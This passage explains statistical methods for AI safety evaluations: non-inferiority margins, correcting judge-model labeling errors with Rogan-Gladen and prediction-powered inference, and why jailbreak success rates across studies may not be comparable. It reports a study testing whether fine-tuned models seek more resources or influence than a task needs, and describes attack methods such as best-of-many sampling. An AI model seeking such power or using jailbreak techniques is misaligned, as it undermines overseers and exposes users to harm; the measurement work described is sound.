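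An *equivalence test* uses two one-sided tests to rule out changes of Δ or more in either direction. It is useful when a shift either way would be a problem, such as in how often a model refuses. A *non-inferiority test* rules out only a worsening of Δ or more, which is usually what matters for failure rates. Each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, so the evaluator can check a 90% interval for the change, which leaves 5% on each side. For equivalence, the whole interval must lie between −Δ and Δ, while for non-inferiority only the upper limit must be below Δ.

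Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to accept a new system prompt only if it raises the failure rate by less than 3 percentage points. The table gives four possible results, each with a 90% Bonett-Price interval for the increase in percentage points.

| Prompts | b | c | Exact McNemar p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | −3.3 to 5.2 | undecided |
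| 500 | 14 | 10 | 0.54 | −0.9 to 2.5 | any increase is below 3 points |
| 5,000 | 140 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.3 to 1.3 | a real increase, but below 3 points |
| 500 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 | 1.9 to 6.1 | a real increase, possibly above 3 points |

The results with 100 prompts and with 14 against 10 are both far from significant, and the observed increases are similar (1 point and 0.8 points). Only the larger of these two evaluations rules out an increase of 3 points. With 5,000 prompts, the increase is statistically significant but still within the margin, so a developer who rejected every system prompt that showed a significant increase would reject an acceptable one.

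If the condition really has no effect, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs about

$$n=\frac{\psi\,(1.645+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

prompts. Random responses alone can make ψ large. Two runs of a model that fails 5% of the time on every prompt disagree on 9.5% of prompts, as calculated earlier. With one sample per prompt, showing that such a model is within 3 points of itself takes about 650 prompts, and showing that it is within 1 point takes about 5,900.

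### Who sets the margin

The conclusion depends on the margin Δ, which no formula can supply. Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to ask what size of effect would change a decision, and to state and justify the margin prominently. Some fields have fixed conventions. For generic drugs, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the average measurements must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

Lakens suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect with enough power. This would be a bad rule for safety evaluations, because it would allow more harm the less testing a developer did. By the formula above, a developer who tested the randomly failing model on only 100 prompts would get a margin of 7.7 points, which is more than the model's entire failure rate.

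A better margin is based on the consequences of failure. If a medical assistant answers a million questions a month of the kind tested, a 3-point increase in its failure rate means 30,000 more failures a month. That might be tolerable for clumsy wording but is plainly intolerable for dangerous doses, so different categories need different margins. The margin should also depend on the baseline, since a 3-point increase is modest from 30% but quadruples a rate of 1%. The developer benefits from a wide margin while users bear the risk, so a regulator or another outside party should approve the margin before anyone sees the results.

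If each version only has to be within 3 points of the previous one, ten acceptable updates could raise the failure rate by almost 30 points. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing every version with one fixed reference model.

### Checking that the evaluation can detect a change

Poor measurement can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If the prompts rarely provoke failures, or the judge overlooks them, both conditions will appear to have failure rates near zero and the difference will look small. To trust the result, an evaluator needs evidence that the same prompts and judge would have detected a harmful change.

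Kaplan (2026) built such checks into *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of methods that make models cheaper to run. A judge model rated responses to 220 prompts on a 1–7 scale. Before the run, Kaplan fixed an equivalence bound of ±0.3 points and predicted the result for every method.

As a null test, Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on every prompt. The average difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.08, which includes the true value of zero. As a positive control, the study included two shortcuts that skip some of the model's layers and had lowered quality in earlier tests. The judge detected both losses, which were about twice as large as predicted. These checks make it convincing that the model with 4-bit weights was equivalent to the original. The model with 3-bit weights was not equivalent,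 and its loss ranged from 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems to 1.1 on multi-step mathematics.

Kaplan then adapted the method to safety in the drift study described earlier, where two samples of the same model differed significantly about as often as expected by chance. For that study, Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. A set of 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the models would seek more resources or influence than their task required. The study reports the smallest change it had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the main model, this was about 3 points on the self-interest questions and 11 to 15 points on a set of 35 harmful requests.

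When the main model could reason before answering, training on 75% harmful advice had no detectable effect on self-interest. Its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than that of a version trained only on correct advice, and the 90% interval for the difference was within ±3 points. Kaplan planned the experiments with ±5 points in mind but did not fix that bound before measuring, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a fixed margin. The interval also excludes variation between servers.

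The larger problem was that the test covered only the model with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it could reason first. The narrow interval was sound for the setting tested, but it would not apply if an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

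## What happens to these methods when the judge makes mistakes?

Take a model with a true failure rate of 2% and a judge that is right about 95% of the time. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures that it labels as failures, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of real passes that it labels as passes, is 95%. On average it reports a failure rate of

$$0.90\times0.02+0.05\times0.98=0.067$$

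This is more than three times the true rate. Passes are so common here that the 5% the judge wrongly flags make up almost three quarters of all its flags.

None of the three methods accounts for these errors, so collecting more responses only narrows the Wilson interval around 6.7%. The true rate of 2% is outside the interval at every sample size in the table.

| Responses | Flagged as failures | 95% Wilson interval |
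|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 3.7% to 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 67 | 5.3% to 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 670 | 6.2% to 7.2% |

A judge that misses failures is more dangerous because it produces cells with no flagged failures. By the rule of three, 300 responses with nothing flagged put the judged rate below 1%. If the judge catches only one real failure in five, the true rate could still be 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, points out that a judged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

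### False failure transitions

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity under both conditions, it shrinks real differences but doesn't create false ones. The judged difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. McNemar's test loses some power, but its false-positive rate stays at the nominal level.

McNemar's test can mislead when the judge errs more often under one condition than the other. Suppose a rewording has no effect on the failure rate but makes the model's refusals longer, and the judge's specificity drops from 95% to 90% on the longer text. Of 500 prompts, the same 10 fail under both conditions. If the judge's errors are independent, it will record about 47 changes from pass to failure and 23 from failure to pass. None of these changes is real, but the chi-square statistic is 8.2 and the p-value is 0.004. With 5,000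 prompts at the same rates, the p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁸.

Benjamini-Hochberg can't remove this error because it limits false rejections of the hypothesis that the judged rates are equal, and here the judged rates do differ. If the same bias affected 20 such comparisons, the procedure at a 5% false discovery rate would reject about 16 of the 20 null hypotheses, and all 16 rejections would be wrong about the model.

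A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other. The paper also cites a real case in which two kinds of judge often mistook one Claude model's unusual way of refusing for harmful compliance, but rarely made this error on other models.

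### High agreement with people does not prevent this

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how well it agrees with human labels, often using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and ran standard tests on their uncorrected labels. For pass-or-fail data, a higher κ lowered the false-positive rate, but the rate was still about 37% at a κ of 0.81. For ratings on a 1–5 scale, agreement was a less reliable guide. On several agreement measures, the false-positive rate peaked at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect", and fell back to 5% only above 0.99.

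A false positive comes from a difference in the judge's bias between conditions, while an agreement score pools all the conditions and also counts random errors. A judge with few random errors therefore scores well, but the lower noise also makes a small difference in bias more likely to produce a significant result.

Arawjo also shows this happening with real judges. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed well with those of trained raters on a random sample (weighted κ of 0.66). The models' uncorrected scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairwise comparisons stayed significant after a Holm correction. The raters' own scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on one topic slightly too high and essays on another slightly too low.

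In the medical grid, the three judges gave the same label to only 36.1% of responses. Fleiss' κ, which extends the measure to more than two judges, was 0.26. The judges disagreed partly about whether a response was a refusal or a hedge, which doesn't affect the failure rate, but the failure rates based on each judge's labels also differ greatly.

| Wording | Language model (primary) | Text-matching rules | Entailment model |
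|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| "You must answer" | 32.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| "Ignore all you know" | 32.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Question repeated three times | 37.3% | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| Doctor's advice | 43.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Medical board exam | 53.1% | 33.3% | 9.9% |

The published Wilson interval for the baseline, 25.8% to 32.3%, excludes the estimates from both other judges. Buskila accepts that the absolute rates depend on the judge but argues that the ordering of the wordings does not. The table supports this only for the exam wording, which raises the failure rate under every judge. The doctor wording raises it under the primary judge but lowers it by 5.4 points under the text-matching rules. The effect of repeating the question also reverses under the entailment model. So for two of the three effects that survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the direction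 depends on which judge is right. All three judges are automatic, so comparing them can't show which one is right.

Other evaluations have the same problem. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used a second judge to relabel the same attacks and responses from Garak, a popular open-source tool that attacks language models automatically. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

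Asking the same judge several times does little to correct its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge each item ten times. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, the ten votes carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent votes, so a majority vote mostly repeats the judge's original mistake.

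### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Write q for the judged failure rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then

$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

For a judged rate of 6.7%, the estimator gives 0.017/0.85 = 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in screening tests.

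In practice the evaluator has to estimate Se and Sp from responses that people have also labelled, and the interval must include that uncertainty. With n judged responses, and human labels for m₁ real failures and m₀ real passes, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{p^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}$$

Suppose only the judge labels 1,000 responses, and people also label a separate random sample of 200, finding 4 failures and 196 passes. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly. The 95% interval runs from below zero to about 6%. Having the judge label more responses would help little, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 1.8 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the specificity.

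Simulation can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled its data 10,000 times, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions each time, applied the estimator, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Simulation also lets the evaluator resample whole clusters.

The estimator is weakest at low failure rates, where a small change in the judge's specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, a judged rate of 6.7% would imply a true rate of 4.3%. At 93%, the estimate would be −0.4%. Most analysts replace negative estimates with zero, but that zero doesn't show that the model is safe. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The estimate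 also becomes unstable when the judge does little better than guessing, because Se + Sp is then close to 1 and the denominator is near zero.

Borrowing error rates from elsewhere is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that using one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge errs equally on all of them. This excludes the unequal errors that produce false failure transitions. Estimating the error rates separately for each condition avoids this assumption but gives less precise results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately, using a human audit of 288 rows, and got an interval of −14.6 to 19.7 points for the difference between them.

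### A health study that corrected its rates

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used the Rogan-Gladen estimator in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They gave 131 difficult medical prompts to 15 models, and a detector built from several language model agents checked the responses for false or invented medical claims. On 260 responses with known labels, the detector had an accuracy of 81.9% and a sensitivity of 83.2%. The published figures imply a specificity of about 80%. They adjusted their intervals for these errors with 10,000 simulated draws.

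At this level of accuracy, the correction would raise a raw rate of 65% to about 71% and widen the margin of error from about 8 points to 15.

However, the labelled examples came from two sources. The positives were prompts that had reliably made older models hallucinate, and the negatives were near-ideal answers that doctors had checked. Ordinary correct answers are probably harder to tell from hallucinations than near-ideal answers are, so the detector's specificity on the 15 models may well be below 80%. If it were 70%, the corrected rate would be 66% instead of 71%. Correcting for the detector's errors was still better than ignoring them, but the adjusted intervals don't include this uncertainty about specificity. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their permitted limits, handles a similar problem by reporting corrected rates beside the uncorrected ones as a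 sensitivity analysis.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error directly on a random sample of the responses under study.

1. The judge labels every response.
2. The evaluator picks some responses completely at random, and people label them without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. The evaluator calculates the human failure rate h and the judge's rate q₁ on that sample, and the judge's rate q₂ on the remaining responses.
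4. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p=h+\lambda\,(q_2-q_1)$$

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The original method uses λ = 1, which subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labeled responses from its flag rate on the rest. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For example, people might find 4 failures in 200 responses, while the judge flags 14 of those 200 and 67 of another 1,000. The estimate is then 1.7% with λ = 1 and 1.9% with λ = 0.22, which is roughly the value that minimizes the variance here.

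Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. Their formulas give these standard errors for a true rate of 2%.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 1,200 judge labels, uncorrected | 0.7 (around the wrong rate, 6.7%) |
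| Rogan-Gladen | 2.1 |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 1.8 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 1.0 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.22 | 0.9 |

At a 2% failure rate, both simpler corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 247. If the model failed 30% of the time, the same judge would make them as informative as almost 500, because its labels would correlate much more strongly with the human ones. Arawjo recommends using a judge only when the squared correlation between its labels and human ones is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2. At the 2% failure rate, this judge's squared correlation is only 0.23, even though it agrees with people on 95% of responses.

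Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes about which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with human labels for a random 10% of the data. In some comparisons, the uncorrected judge's 90% intervals contained the true rate 0% of the time. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 points wide. PPI++ intervals contained it close to 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

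PPI fails if the human labels are wrong or the sample isn't random. An evaluator who labels only the interesting responses, or who adjusts the judge's instructions after looking at the labelled ones, will underestimate the judge's errors. Very small samples are also a problem. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per condition and suggests at least 30, but 30 responses from a model that fails 2% of the time will contain no failures 55% of the time. If the judge also flags none of them, PPI treats the judge as perfect.

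When failures are rare, it makes sense to check a larger share of the responses that the judge flags. Of 1,200 responses, the evaluator could label all of the roughly 80 flagged ones and a random 120 of the rest, then weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. The standard error falls to about 0.55 points. But there is about a three in four chance that the 120 sampled unflagged responses will contain no failures, so the evaluator should use an exact upper limit for the failure rate among unflagged responses.

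Comparing two conditions requires human labels for the same prompts under both. McNemar's test has no prediction-powered inference (PPI) version, so Arawjo's package replaces it with a corrected paired t-test on the per-prompt differences. In the essay example, the corrected analysis gave a p-value of 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the overall difference was significant 5% of the time.

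### Rates that measure different things

Even with perfect labels, some pairs of failure rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. For the first attack, the original researchers drew 392 responses per request across many sampling settings, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. For the second, they drew a single response. Even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests with no attack to a small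 Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

The prompts can also fail to match their label. One widely cited set of "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the set's ten prompts on political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Similarly, in Buskila's drug-combination questions, a firm warning against taking ibuprofen with warfarin counts as a failure because the model card forbids such verdicts, although the advice is medically sound. The 87% baseline rate therefore measures how often the model breaks a rule, and the rate of harmful advice could be much lower.

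An interval covers only the chance error in estimating whatever the procedure measures, so it can't repair such a mismatch. With unlimited data, both intervals would shrink to zero width, but one attack's rate would still be the chance of success in 392 tries and the other's the chance in one. Rogan-Gladen and PPI don't help either, because they correct the labels. The evaluator has to give both attacks the same number of tries and count successes in the same way. The evaluator can do this after the fact only if the original researchers kept every individual response. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.
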